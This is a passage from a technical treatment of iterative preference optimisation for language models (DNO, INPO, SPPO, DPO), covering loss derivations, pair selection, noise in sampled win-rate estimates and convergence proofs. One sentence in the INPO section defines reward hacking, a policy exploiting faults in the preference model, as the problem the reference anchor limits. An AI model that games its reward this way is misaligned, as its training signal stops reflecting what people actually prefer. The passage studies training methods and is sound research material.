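3. Responses that score 5 or 6 can be winners. Each forms a pair with every response at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner is the student's.
4. Some pairs from earlier rounds return: at most 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
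5. The student trains for at most one pass on these pairs with the DPO loss, taking π_t as the reference policy and β = 0.1 or 0.05.

This procedure does not use win rates. The published algorithm ranks the candidates by sampled pairwise comparisons, but the experiments use the scores instead. A single score per response cannot express a cycle among the six candidates, but neither can a win rate against π_t, which is also a single number per response. A score could stand in for the win rate if it fell as the competing responses improved. The only slight evidence of this is that the teacher's answers, which were fixed in advance, averaged 4.99 points in the first round and 4.59 in the third, but each round used different prompts. Tsai and colleagues saw a similar fall and could not tell whether harder prompts or relative scoring caused it.

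The first round is also not pure self-play, because it includes the teacher's answers. The teacher's answer beat one of the student's in about half of that round's 61,000 new pairs. By the third round, the teacher's answer won in 7,100 of about 50,000 pairs, while the student's answer beat the teacher's in 32,400.

### Whether rescaling justifies the hard labels

The DPO loss is the DNO loss with z = 1 for every pair. But z cannot exceed 0.73, so replacing it with 1 needs justification.

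Rosset and colleagues argue that multiplying all win rates and the weight 1/η on the KL divergence by a constant c scales the round's objective by c, so the exact update stays the same. The target for a pair, however, becomes σ(c · difference in win rates). With c = 10, the target for A against C rises from 0.574 to 0.95, which is close to a hard label, but the target for A against B, whose win rates differ by only 0.1, is still 0.73. A larger c would bring this target close to a hard label too, but it would weaken the error bound. They therefore discard pairs with narrow margins and keep those with wide margins, for which a moderate c is enough.

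The argument makes the target nearly 1, but setting it to exactly 1 changes where training stops. At z = 0.95, the loss for A and C has its minimum at the correct gap of 0.3η, but at z = 1 it has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine where training stops, instead of the win rates. With β = 0.1, a gap of 3 nats reduces the weight on a pair only from 0.50 to 0.43.

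The step size also becomes ambiguous. The coefficient β in the DPO loss equals c/η, so β = 0.1 could mean η = 10 without rescaling or η = 100 with c = 10. The theory suggests a larger coefficient than in the unscaled loss. Rosset and colleagues chose their coefficient through a brief search, and both values are typical for DPO.

Tsai and colleagues raise a different objection, that a wide gap on a rating scale is not a calibrated gap in win rates. They also point out that every pair has the same weight at the first step of a round, however far apart its scores are. They varied the minimum margin from one to five points, which cut the selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points and did not rise steadily with the margin. These results are weak evidence either way, because they come from single runs and the number of updates changed along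 with the margin. A sweep over β at a fixed margin would test the rescaling directly, but they did not run one.

Some evidence supports filtering itself. In a test with ordinary offline DPO, Rosset and colleagues removed the third of 63,000 pairs with the narrowest margins, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 9.6% to 11.6%. Less noisy labels would explain that gain without reference to rescaling.

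DNO-Prct is therefore best understood as repeated DPO with careful selection of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an online version of DPO. Rosset and colleagues say the similarity is deliberate and suggest that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference model, but the rescaling argument is too loose to establish this.

### INPO's two anchors

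INPO uses the preference game with a penalty for leaving π_ref. In each round it reduces a response's win rate by τ · log [π_t(y)/π_ref(y)], a charge on responses that earlier rounds have already made more probable. The ideal round becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

The new policy starts from a blend of π_t and π_ref instead of from π_t alone. To remove Z, Zhang and colleagues again take the difference between two responses. They define

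h_t(π; y, y') = log [π(y)/π(y')] − (1−ητ) · log [π_t(y)/π_t(y')] − ητ · log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')]

This is the gap measured from the blend. In the first round π_t equals π_ref, and h_t is the same gap that DNO uses. At the ideal update,

h_t(π_{t+1}; y, y') = η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))

Staying near π_t keeps the rounds stable, and staying near π_ref limits *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits faults in the preference model. In the notation used here, the published settings are η = 200 and ητ = 1/3. If earlier rounds have widened the gap between A and C by 9 nats relative to π_ref, the next round starts from a widening of 6 nats, so a third of the change is lost unless new comparisons restore it.

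Averaging the squared difference between the two sides of the last equation over pairs from π_t gives a loss that is zero only for the ideal update. This loss still contains two win rates.

### One comparison in place of two win rates

INPO removes the win rates by comparing the two responses with each other, once. With y_w the winner and y_l the loser, its loss is

E[( h_t(π; y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²]

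where y and y' are independent draws from π_t and the winner is y with probability P(y ≻ y'). The target is the same for every pair, which looks as if it should erase all differences between narrow and decisive preferences. It does not, because a pair of responses can receive either label. A beats C in 80% of comparisons. The gap between A and C therefore has a target of +η/2 in 80% of cases and −η/2 in the other 20%, and the average is 0.3η, the right value.

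The averages do not match so neatly for every pair in every game, but the two losses still have the same minimum. To prove it, define

g(y) = log π(y) − (1−ητ) · log π_t(y) − ητ · log π_ref(y)

so that h_t = g(y) − g(y'). Let v(y) be the win rate P(y ≻ π_t), and let s be +1 if y wins the comparison and −1 if y' wins. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of h_t, so h_t(π; y_w, y_l) = s · h_t(π; y, y'). In the steps below, h stands for h_t(π; y, y').

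**Expand both squares.** Apart from terms that do not depend on π, and since s² = 1,

- loss with win rates = E[h²] − 2η · E[h · (v(y) − v(y'))]
- loss with labels = E[h²] − η · E[s · h]

The two are equal if E[s · h] = 2 · E[h · (v(y) − v(y'))].

**Work out the label term.** For a given pair, s averages 2P(y ≻ y') − 1. Multiply this by g(y) and average over y'. Because y' is an independent draw from π_t, P(y ≻ y') averages to v(y), and the result is E[(2v(y) − 1) · g(y)]. The part with −g(y') contributes the same amount, since exchanging the two responses reverses both signs. Hence

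E[s · h] = 2 · E[(2v(y) − 1) · g(y)]

**Work out the win-rate term.** Multiplying out (g(y) − g(y')) · (v(y) − v(y')) and using independence gives 2E[v(y) · g(y)] − 2E[v(y)] · E[g(y)]. The average win rate of π_t against itself is 1/2, so

E[h · (v(y) − v(y'))] = E[(2v(y) − 1) · g(y)]

Twice this is the label term, which completes the proof.

In the cycle from the three-person example, every response has a win rate of 1/2 against the equal mixture of the three, so the gaps should be zero. Taken pair by pair, however, the labels average η/6 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of gaps can match all three averages, and the least-squares fit sets each gap to zero. Averaging across the pairs therefore cancels their separate errors, as long as all the pairs are present in the right proportions.

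This use of a constant target comes from IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues published in 2023 for pairs from a fixed distribution. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues turned it into online IPO, which draws fresh pairs from the policy as it changes. Online IPO measures the gap relative to π_ref only, not π_t, and fits it to a constant 1/(2τ).

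### The pairs that the proof needs and the pairs that INPO used

The proof uses three facts about the data. The two responses are sampled independently from the same distribution, that distribution is π_t, and every comparison stays in the training set with a label sampled from the preference model.

A version of the result holds if the pairs come from some other distribution μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows for IPO that training on independent pairs from μ makes the policy fit win rates against μ, so the sampling distribution determines the opponent. In DNO's exact loss and in REBEL, the targets are computed separately, and the choice of pairs affects only accuracy. Gao and colleagues could therefore train REBEL on the best and worst of five responses without changing the intended update. INPO does not require estimated win rates, but changing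 how its pairs are chosen can change its target.

Its experiments nevertheless select pairs in much the same way. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses and looked for the best and the worst. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, these were the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. With a pairwise model, they ran a tournament that began with four comparisons, then matched winners against winners and losers against losers. The eleventh and final comparison matched the overall winner against the overall loser, and they kept the pair only if the winner won again.

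The two responses in such a pair are not independent draws from π_t. One resembles a best-of-eight response and the other a worst-of-eight response, while middling ones rarely appear. The pairs also leave out ties and reversals in the final comparison, although the proof relies on reversed labels to reflect the strength of a preference. If A always enters as the winner and C as the loser, the loss has its minimum at a gap of η/2. At η = 200 this is 100 nats, whereas the win rates imply 60, and it would still be 100 nats if the preference were narrow.

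The table shows the gap between A and C that minimizes each loss. It uses η = 10 (β = 0.1 for DPO) and assumes the first round, when INPO's anchors coincide. The last three rows also assume training on this pair alone.

| Loss and data | Gap at the minimum, in nats |
|---|---|
| DNO with exact win rates | 3 |
| INPO with independent pairs and random labels | 3 |
| INPO with A always the winner | 5 |
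| DPO with A the winner in 80% of pairs | 13.9 |
| DPO with A always the winner | no minimum |

INPO's squared loss still has one advantage over DNO-Prct, which is that its target is finite even on selected pairs, and going beyond it raises the loss. This advantage may be small at η = 200, where the target of 100 nats is probably far beyond what one round achieves. The push on each pair would then hardly weaken during training, as with SPPO at η = 1000.

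Selection can also place a response above one that usually beats it. In the three-person cycle, leaving out all comparisons between A and C would put A above B and B above C by η/6 each. A would then be η/3 above C, although C beats A two times in three. The tournament removes pairs somewhat differently, but it breaks the same balance between them. Selection may still help in practice, since wide margins make wrong labels less likely. The experiments test the loss and the selection together, so they do not measure how well the loss works on the data its proof describes.

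Sampling pairs only from π_t, as INPO's proof requires, also has a drawback, because the pairs contain only what π_t already tends to write. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO stays far from the equilibrium unless the total number of pairs is on the order of e^(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and 70 billion at τ = 0.01. The game is a worst case, in which the policy almost never samples the responses that matter. Their method, ENPO, pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from a separate "explorer" policy, chosen to expose parts of the game that the data cover poorly. These pairs do not meet the conditions of INPO's proof, and ENPO's loss again uses differences between estimated win rates.

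## Estimating a win rate from a handful of samples

The win rate P(y ≻ π_t) averages over everything the current policy might write, so nobody can compute it exactly. SPPO replaces it with an average over the K responses sampled for the same prompt:

estimated win rate of y_i = (1/K) · Σ P(y_i ≻ y_k), summed over k = 1, …, K

Wu and colleagues used K = 5 sampled responses. Estimating the win rate from so few samples introduces four kinds of error. The average over a few opponents is noisy, the sum includes a comparison of y_i with itself, training keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and some judges return a win or a loss where the formula needs a probability. The calculations below assume the preference model's probabilities are correct, since more samples would not remove its systematic errors.

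### How noisy five samples are

Let v be a response's true win rate, and let s² be the variance of P(y ≻ y') as the opponent y' varies. The other K − 1 responses are independent draws from π_t, so each adds a term with mean v and variance s². The self-comparison always adds 1/2 and has no variance. Dividing the sum by K gives the estimate a variance of

(K − 1) · s² / K²

How large s² is depends on how decisive the comparisons are. It reaches its maximum, v(1 − v), when P is 0 or 1 in every comparison. In that case, for v = 0.6 and K = 5, the standard deviation is √(4 × 0.24) / 5, or about 0.20. At η = 1000, this adds about 196 nats of noise to a target whose correct value is 100.

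With all-or-nothing comparisons and K = 5, the estimate can only be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A response whose true win rate is 60% gets a negative target in 18% of cases and a target of zero in another 35%.

Graded probabilities greatly reduce the noise. Response A in the earlier three-response example has nearly the same win rate, 0.59, but its probabilities against the three possible opponents are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so its s² is only 0.013. The standard deviation at K = 5 is then 0.045, or 45 nats at η = 1000.

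Noise with an average of zero does less damage than one would expect from these numbers. In a squared loss, it adds only its variance to the expected loss, and that variance does not depend on the policy being trained. With unlimited prompts, the same policy therefore minimizes the loss as would with the average target. Almost the same holds for DNO's exact loss, which passes the difference in win rates through a sigmoid, because the sigmoid is nearly straight between −1 and 1.

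The normalizing constant is much more sensitive because it averages exponentials of the win rates. Suppose every comparison is a coin flip, so log Z should equal η/2. If estimates from five responses replace the true win rates, the average value of Z is e^(η/2) · cosh(η/10)⁴. Its logarithm is 6.7 instead of 5 at η = 10, and 897 instead of 500 at η = 1000. An estimate of Z from five responses would therefore mostly reflect noise, which is a practical reason to use a constant or take differences.

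The sum-to-one condition also links the errors within one prompt, because the K estimates must average exactly 1/2, however good or bad the sampled responses are. If all five are worse than the policy's usual responses, the best of them still tends to get a positive target.

### Comparing a response with itself

The self-comparison pulls every estimate towards 1/2. Averaged over possible opponents, the estimate is

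1/2 + ((K − 1)/K) · (v − 1/2)

A true win rate of 0.9 becomes an estimate of 0.82 at K = 5 and 0.7 at K = 2. The true average also includes the case where the policy repeats the same response, but a long response has almost no chance of appearing twice. The estimate gives this case a weight of 1/K.

Leaving out the self-comparison and dividing by K − 1 removes the bias. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) defines the win rate of a reasoning trace this way. The correction also increases the noise. For v = 0.6 and comparisons scored as either a full win or a loss, the standard deviation at K = 5 rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

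For SPPO, including the self-comparison hardly matters as long as K stays fixed. It multiplies every margin over 1/2 by the same factor, so η = 1000 with the self-comparison gives the same targets as η = 800 without it. It matters in an experiment that varies K, because the size of the targets then changes along with their accuracy.

### Training on the best and worst of five

SPPO can train on all five responses, but Wu and colleagues used only two to make the comparison with earlier iterative DPO experiments fair. They chose the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, and used the same comparisons to estimate the win rates they trained on. A response that did well by chance is more likely to be chosen as the winner, and its estimated win rate will be too high.

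Suppose all five responses are equally good and every comparison is a coin flip. The five responses form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sets of results. The top response wins four comparisons in 320 of them, three in 680 and two in 24. Adding the half point for the self-comparison and dividing by five gives recorded win rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with an average of

(320 × 0.9 + 680 × 0.7 + 24 × 0.5) / 1,024 = 0.76

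By symmetry, the loser's recorded win rate averages 0.24. At η = 1000 the targets are about +258 and −258 nats, although the correct target for both responses is zero. If the five responses had a strict ranking and the better one always won, the targets would be +400 and −400. A prompt whose comparisons carry no information therefore produces targets about two thirds as large as those from a prompt with a strict ranking.

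Which of the equal responses gets the positive target is random, so the expected push on each is still zero. But the random targets add noise to the gradient and move the policy away from π_t for no benefit.

A preference model that gave equal responses probabilities near 50% would largely avoid this problem. In *S-SPPO*, Chen and colleagues found that PairRM often does not. They measured the similarity of winner and loser with a text-embedding model and found large margins even for pairs with a similarity above 0.9. Their remedy is to shrink the margin on purpose:

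calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (estimated win rate − 1/2)

The general formula defines S as a response's average similarity to the other samples, but in practice S is the similarity between the winner and the loser. At S = 0.9, a recorded win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and the target at η = 1000 falls from 400 nats to 40. Unlike the shrinkage from self-comparison, this adjustment changes the relative weight of different pairs. It assumes that similar texts are about equally good, which can fail when a correct solution and an incorrect one differ by a single digit.

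The table shows how these errors change with K. The second and third columns assume all-or-nothing comparisons. For K ≥ 8, the values for the coin-flip winner come from a normal approximation.

| K | Standard deviation, true win rate 0.6 | Average estimate, true win rate 0.9 | Recorded win rate of the coin-flip winner | Comparisons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |
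| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 4,950 |

The selection error barely changes between K = 2 and K = 8. Each response's estimate becomes more precise, but the winner is the luckiest of a larger group, and the two effects nearly cancel. Estimating the recorded win rates against fresh opponents, sampled after the selection, would correct the error with less computation than a larger K. The winner's recorded win rate would then average 0.5 when every comparison is a coin flip.

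ENPO, which Nan and colleagues designed for better exploration, estimates win rates against a separate set of responses. In each round it draws this set anew from the current policy, compares every stored training response with each response in the set, and averages the results. This also avoids comparing a response with itself.

### Judges that return only a win or a loss

PairRM outputs a probability. A human annotator, or a language model asked which answer is better, usually returns a verdict. If the judge prefers y to y' with probability P(y ≻ y'), the verdict adds randomness of its own, and the variance of a single comparison becomes

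s² + average of P(y ≻ y') · (1 − P(y ≻ y')) = v(1 − v)

A single verdict still has the all-or-nothing variance, however close the underlying preferences are. For response A, that variance is 0.242, about 19 times the 0.013 from exact probabilities. It would take about 19 verdicts, each against a new opponent, to estimate A's win rate as precisely as one exact probability does.

Asking the judge about the same pair again reduces only the randomness of the verdict. Using a new opponent also reduces the sampling noise, but requires generating another response. Generating that response is probably more expensive than judging it with a small preference model, though a verdict from a large commercial judge may cost more.

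The noise also matters more as training succeeds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, scored the same group of answers repeatedly with a language-model judge. One answer's scores varied about as much between repetitions as scores varied between answers in the group. They expect the problem to grow as a policy's answers become more alike, and recommend pairwise comparison because judges make relative judgments more consistently. Pairwise verdicts have a similar problem, however. If a policy's responses all have win rates between 0.48 and 0.52, a win rate estimated from five samples still has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

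Many judges also favour answers in one position, either first or second. *ArenaRL* runs every comparison in both orders and adds the scores, which doubles the number of judge calls. Zhou and colleagues choose the order at random for each comparison, which turns the bias into noise without adding judge calls.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing all pairs among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight responses. The knockout tournament that Zhang and colleagues used for INPO takes 11 for the same number.

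The knockout needs fewer comparisons because it collects less information. It yields one winner and one loser, with no win rate for either, and one unlucky verdict can eliminate a good response. A response that beats every rival 80% of the time wins all three rounds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The final check, in which the winner must beat the loser, removes some noise. If all eight responses were equal and the verdicts were independent coin flips, the check would discard half the pairs.

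Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep estimates accurate with fewer comparisons, mostly for reinforcement learning that uses the results as rewards. *ArenaRL* first compares every response with an "anchor", the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. It then uses the results to seed a knockout tournament so that strong responses do not meet in the first round. For eight responses this takes 14 comparisons, half as many as comparing all pairs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the estimates are nearly as accurate as those from all pairs, whereas random pairing often eliminated good responses early.

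Zhou and colleagues compare each new response with three earlier ones: the current best, the current worst and the one in the middle. This takes 42 comparisons for 16 responses, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The raw win rates are misleading, because a response that happened to be compared with stronger ones looks worse than it is. They therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. But if preferences are cyclic, the fitted scores depend on which pairs were compared and can differ from the win rates that SPPO and DNO need.

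More comparisons do not always produce a better model. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long answers, used a tournament with 21 judge calls per query instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. It scored 6.03 points higher than all-pairs comparison and took about a quarter less time to train. A more accurate win rate probably does not explain the gain, because the tournament made fewer calls. The tournament also changes how rewards are distributed within a group, which could matter more.

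In Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation of DNO-Prct, scoring the six candidates for each prompt together took about 64,000 rating calls for the whole dataset. Comparing all 15 pairs separately would have taken about 960,000. Generating five responses per prompt took three to four hours per round on four A100 processors, and training took six to eight. Rating took about two hours with the calls sent in parallel. At these rates, doubling the number of generated responses would lengthen a round by at least three hours, not counting any extra rating or training.

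### Experiments that varied K

Wu and colleagues compared K = 2 with K = 5 for SPPO on Mistral-7B. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after each round.

| Round | LC win rate, K = 2 | LC win rate, K = 5 | Raw win rate, K = 2 | Raw win rate, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 | 23.53 | 23.51 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 | 27.24 | 27.62 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 | 28.22 | 31.02 |

The SPPO paper concludes that the method is robust to noise in the estimated win rate. The final length-controlled scores at K = 2 and K = 5 are indeed almost equal. The raw win rates differ more, but answers are also longer at K = 5, averaging 2,163 characters against 1,961 at K = 2.

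The experiment changes less than its description suggests. Even at K = 2, the policy generated five responses per prompt, and the PairRM scores over all five determined the winner and the loser. Only the recorded win rates differed. For the winner, the estimate at K = 2 is

(1/2 + P(y_w ≻ y_l)) / 2

which cannot exceed 0.75. The largest possible target at η = 1000 is therefore 250 nats, compared with 400 at K = 5. The winner's and loser's estimates also always add up to one at K = 2, so their targets are equal and opposite. What the experiment shows is that the exact size of the two targets made little difference once ten comparisons had chosen the pair. It does not show that two samples per prompt would be enough.

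Other evidence suggests that a modest change in scale does little harm. When Nan and colleagues doubled INPO's step size and kept the KL penalty weight fixed, the average length-controlled win rate over three runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, fell from 45.8% to 44.2%. This drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs at the larger step size, which was 1.8 points.

Tsai and colleagues varied the number of sampled responses in their re-implementation of DNO-Prct with Llama 3.1 8B. They always included the teacher's answer as an additional candidate.

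| Samples per prompt | Selected pairs | LC win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,733 | 44.90 |
| 3 | 28,346 | 45.96 |
| 5 | 68,524 | 43.90 |
| 7 | 68,819 | 44.15 |

The scores span 2.1 points and show no trend. Each setting had a single run, and the number of training pairs grew tenfold as K increased, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of samples. It also does not test win-rate estimation, because DNO-Prct uses the teacher's ratings. A seventh response adds another candidate but does not average out errors in the ratings of the other six.

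Nan and colleagues' repeated runs show roughly how much win rates can differ by chance. The standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate between runs ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points, depending on the method, its settings and the judge. The 0.27-point gap between SPPO's final scores is smaller than all of these. Even if K had no effect, the scores from four runs with a standard deviation of one point would typically span about two points, so Tsai and colleagues' results are compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

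### Why a small K may be enough

Averaging over prompts is probably the main reason training can work with such noisy targets. Suppose a habit such as answering the question in the first sentence gives a response a 60% win rate on most prompts. A target estimated from five samples then has a mean of 80 nats and a standard deviation of 196. If errors are independent across prompts, averaging over 20,000 prompts reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 nats. The training signal for a widely shared habit is therefore very clear, even though almost every individual target is far off.

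The same reasoning applies to two samples. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* interprets online IPO as a policy-gradient method with a group size of two, where each response is the baseline for the other. The expected gradient is correct, and a larger group only reduces its noise. With a fixed budget, it can therefore be better to sample two responses for each of many prompts than many responses for each of a few.

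Selecting pairs by rank also makes the exact estimates less important. DNO-Prct and INPO use only the order of the two responses, and in SPPO the winner nearly always gets a positive target and the loser a negative one. A larger K then helps mainly by widening the contrast between winner and loser. Under a strict ranking, the best of two responses beats two thirds of the policy's output on average, the best of five beats 83%, and the best of eight beats 89%. Even this effect was missing in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, because fixed rating thresholds decided which pairs qualified. The average ratings stayed near 5.8 for winners and 3.4 for losers at every K.

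More samples also help find rare responses. If the policy gives a kind of answer 1% of the time, that answer appears among five samples for about 5% of prompts, or roughly 1,000 prompts in a round of 20,000. That is probably enough to learn a general habit, but not an answer that matters on only one prompt.

DENPO, the practical version of ENPO, relies on better exploration instead of larger groups. For each prompt, it rates two responses and uses four more samples from the current policy as opponents, whereas INPO in the same experiments sampled eight responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DENPO's best average length-controlled win rate was 47.9% and INPO's was 45.8%. DENPO reached its best result at a step size of about 1,070 with a reduced KL penalty weight, where INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%. DENPO differs from INPO in its exploration, its regularisation and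 how it estimates win rates, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Averaging over prompts cannot correct errors about a single prompt. If one answer is better than another because it gives the right date, comparisons on other prompts carry little information about which date is right, and a wrong label pushes the policy towards the wrong one. AlpacaEval 2.0 is poorly suited to detecting this, because its judge mostly scores general qualities of an answer. Questions with checkable answers would be a better test of whether K has an effect. The test would hold the response pairs fixed, rescale the targets to the same average size and use several runs for each setting.

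## Where repeated rounds lead: from a reward-tilted distribution to a Nash equilibrium

Each exact round of SPPO or DNO tilts the current policy towards the responses that beat it, so the next round has a new starting policy and a new opponent. In theory, repeating such rounds leads to a Nash equilibrium of the preference game, but the proofs concern either the average of many policies or a game with a fixed KL penalty. They also require small or shrinking steps, whereas the published runs took three large steps.

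### How the tilt accumulates

Substituting each round's update into the next gives the policy after T rounds:

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(η · Σ P(y ≻ π_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T

This formula sets no limit on the exponent. If a fixed reward r replaced the win rates, the sum would be T · r(y), and T rounds would be equivalent to a single reward tilt with a KL penalty weight of 1/(ηT). Each round penalises departure from the previous policy, but the penalty for departing from the starting model shrinks with more rounds.

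The win rates in the sum are against different opponents, and they add up to T times the win rate against the *average policy* π̄_T, which answers each prompt with one of π_1, …, π_T picked at random. The new policy therefore favours the responses that do best against this average. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player goes further and always chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

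Two responses are enough to show what gets lost. Let a beat b with probability p. However often the policy gives each of them, a's win rate exceeds b's by exactly p − 1/2, so T rounds multiply the odds of a against b by

exp(ηT · (p − 1/2))

Any preference for a above 50% leads to the same policy, which always answers a, and the strength of the preference affects only how quickly the policy gets there. Starting from even odds at η = 1, a 99% preference reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 for a in 15 rounds, while a 51% preference takes 691 rounds. At η = 1000, one exact round raises the odds to 22,026 to 1 even with a 51% preference.

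### The equilibrium with a fixed anchor

INPO's pull towards π_ref changes this. Starting from π_1 = π_ref, its exact rounds add up to

log [π_{T+1}(y)/π_ref(y)] = η · Σ (1−ητ)^(T−t) · P(y ≻ π_t) + a constant

For ητ between 0 and 1, older win rates count for less, and the total weight never exceeds 1/τ, however many rounds follow.

If the policy settles at some π*, then π_t and π_{t+1} are both π*. Putting that into INPO's update, dividing by π*(y)^(1−ητ) and raising both sides to the power 1/(ητ) gives

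π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z

The right side is also the best reply to π* in the penalised game, so π* is the game's equilibrium. The step size no longer appears in the equation, so it doesn't change the equilibrium, though it does affect the path the policy takes and whether it converges.

The formula resembles the reward tilt but differs in two ways. First, π* appears on both sides, so the formula gives a condition that π* must satisfy but not a direct way to compute it. Second, a win rate cannot exceed 1, while a reward can be arbitrarily large. The table gives the odds between two responses that π_ref produces equally often, with preferences that follow a Bradley-Terry model.

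| Reward gap | Win probability | Reward tilt, β = 1 | Equilibrium, τ = 1 | Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 1.46 | 45 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,026 | 1.65 | 148 |

For nearly equal responses, the equilibrium at τ matches a reward tilt with β = 4τ, but for wide reward gaps the two differ. Raising the gap from 2 to 10 multiplies the reward-tilted odds by almost 3,000 at β = 1, but raises the equilibrium odds by only 13% at τ = 1. The better response already wins 88% of the time at a gap of 2, so its win rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points.

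A moderate τ therefore preserves differences in preference strength that unpenalised self-play removes. The published INPO settings, η = 200 and ητ = 1/3, give τ = 1/600. With a penalty that small, a 51% preference leads to equilibrium odds of about 400 to 1, which is almost as lopsided as having no penalty.

### What the theorems guarantee

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced SPO, which has a guarantee closely related to the one behind SPPO and DNO. SPO rewards each sampled behaviour with the share of the other samples that it beats. Because the game is symmetric, SPO can train one agent against itself instead of training two policies against each other, as earlier approaches did. The paper tested SPO on robotic and game tasks with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Despite the similar name, Wu and colleagues developed SPPO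 independently, for language models.

The proof that the average policy converges is short. Take any fixed competitor μ, average each round's log-ratio equation over μ's responses and add up the T rounds. Since log Z = η/2 + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), the result is

ηT · (P(μ ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2) = KL(μ ‖ π_1) − KL(μ ‖ π_{T+1}) + Σ KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, which keeps each KL term in the sum below η²/8. Dropping the negative term then leaves

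P(μ ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 ≤ KL(μ ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8

The last term grows with the step size η, while the other term shrinks. If η is proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T, the rate in Wu and colleagues' theorem. They assume exact win rates, the true Z, a model that can represent every exact update, and training that finds it. The theorem does not cover the constant η/2 that they use in place of log Z in practice.

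Rosset and colleagues rely on the same result for DNO and expect the errors of individual rounds to add to the bound. They concede that deploying an average of all past policies is unrealistic, and offer another guarantee for the individual rounds. The exact update maximises the win rate against π_t minus a KL penalty. Staying at π_t would score 1/2, so the update must score at least that. Averaging the log-ratio equation over π_{t+1} sharpens their inequality into an equality:

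P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = 1/2 + (1/η) · [KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})]

Every exact round that changes the policy therefore produces a policy that beats the previous one, at any step size. An approximate round does too if it is close enough to the exact one. The guarantee does not cover policies from two or more rounds earlier, and when preferences are cyclic, the new policy can lose to one of those. Rosset and colleagues suggest using validation data to choose the best round.

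For INPO, Zhang and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges. In the notation used here, each exact round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 8C²η²

where C is the larger of 1 and τB, and B is a limit on how far any log-ratio with π_ref can go. A constant step leaves a residual error from the last term. A shrinking step, η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), removes it and gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T+1))

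This result also assumes exact win rates. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of finite samples to future work. Nan and colleagues observe that most theory in this field assumes the preference game is known and studies only how quickly an algorithm solves it.

INPO's update closely resembles Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both start each round from the same blend of π_t and π_ref, but INPO computes win rates against π_t, whereas Nash-MD computes them against the blend. Using the blend gives Nash-MD a bound of 8/(τ²(T+1)), with no limit B on the log-ratios. But nobody can sample whole responses exactly from the blend, because normalising it requires a sum over all texts, so implementations mix the two models' predictions one token at a time.

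Munos and colleagues tested several strengths of this mixing on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained against a blend with a 12.5% share of the initial model beat the pure self-play policy in 59% of comparisons and a conventional RLHF policy in 60%. A policy trained only against the initial model beat the RLHF policy in 15%. They did not tune the methods individually, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking, but the experiment suggests that training against an improving opponent works better than training against a fixed one.

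### A cycle in numbers

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each option a probability of one third. Start with rock at 0.5, paper at 0.3 and scissors at 0.2. Rock's win rate against this policy is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

and the same calculation gives 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors. At η = 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.45, e^0.65 and e^0.40. After normalisation they are about 0.473, 0.347 and 0.180.

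The new policy beats the old one 51.0% of the time, as it must. But its distance from the equilibrium, KL(uniform ‖ π), has grown from 0.070 to 0.075 nats. This happens in every round. The uniform policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so the equation for a competitor μ reduces to

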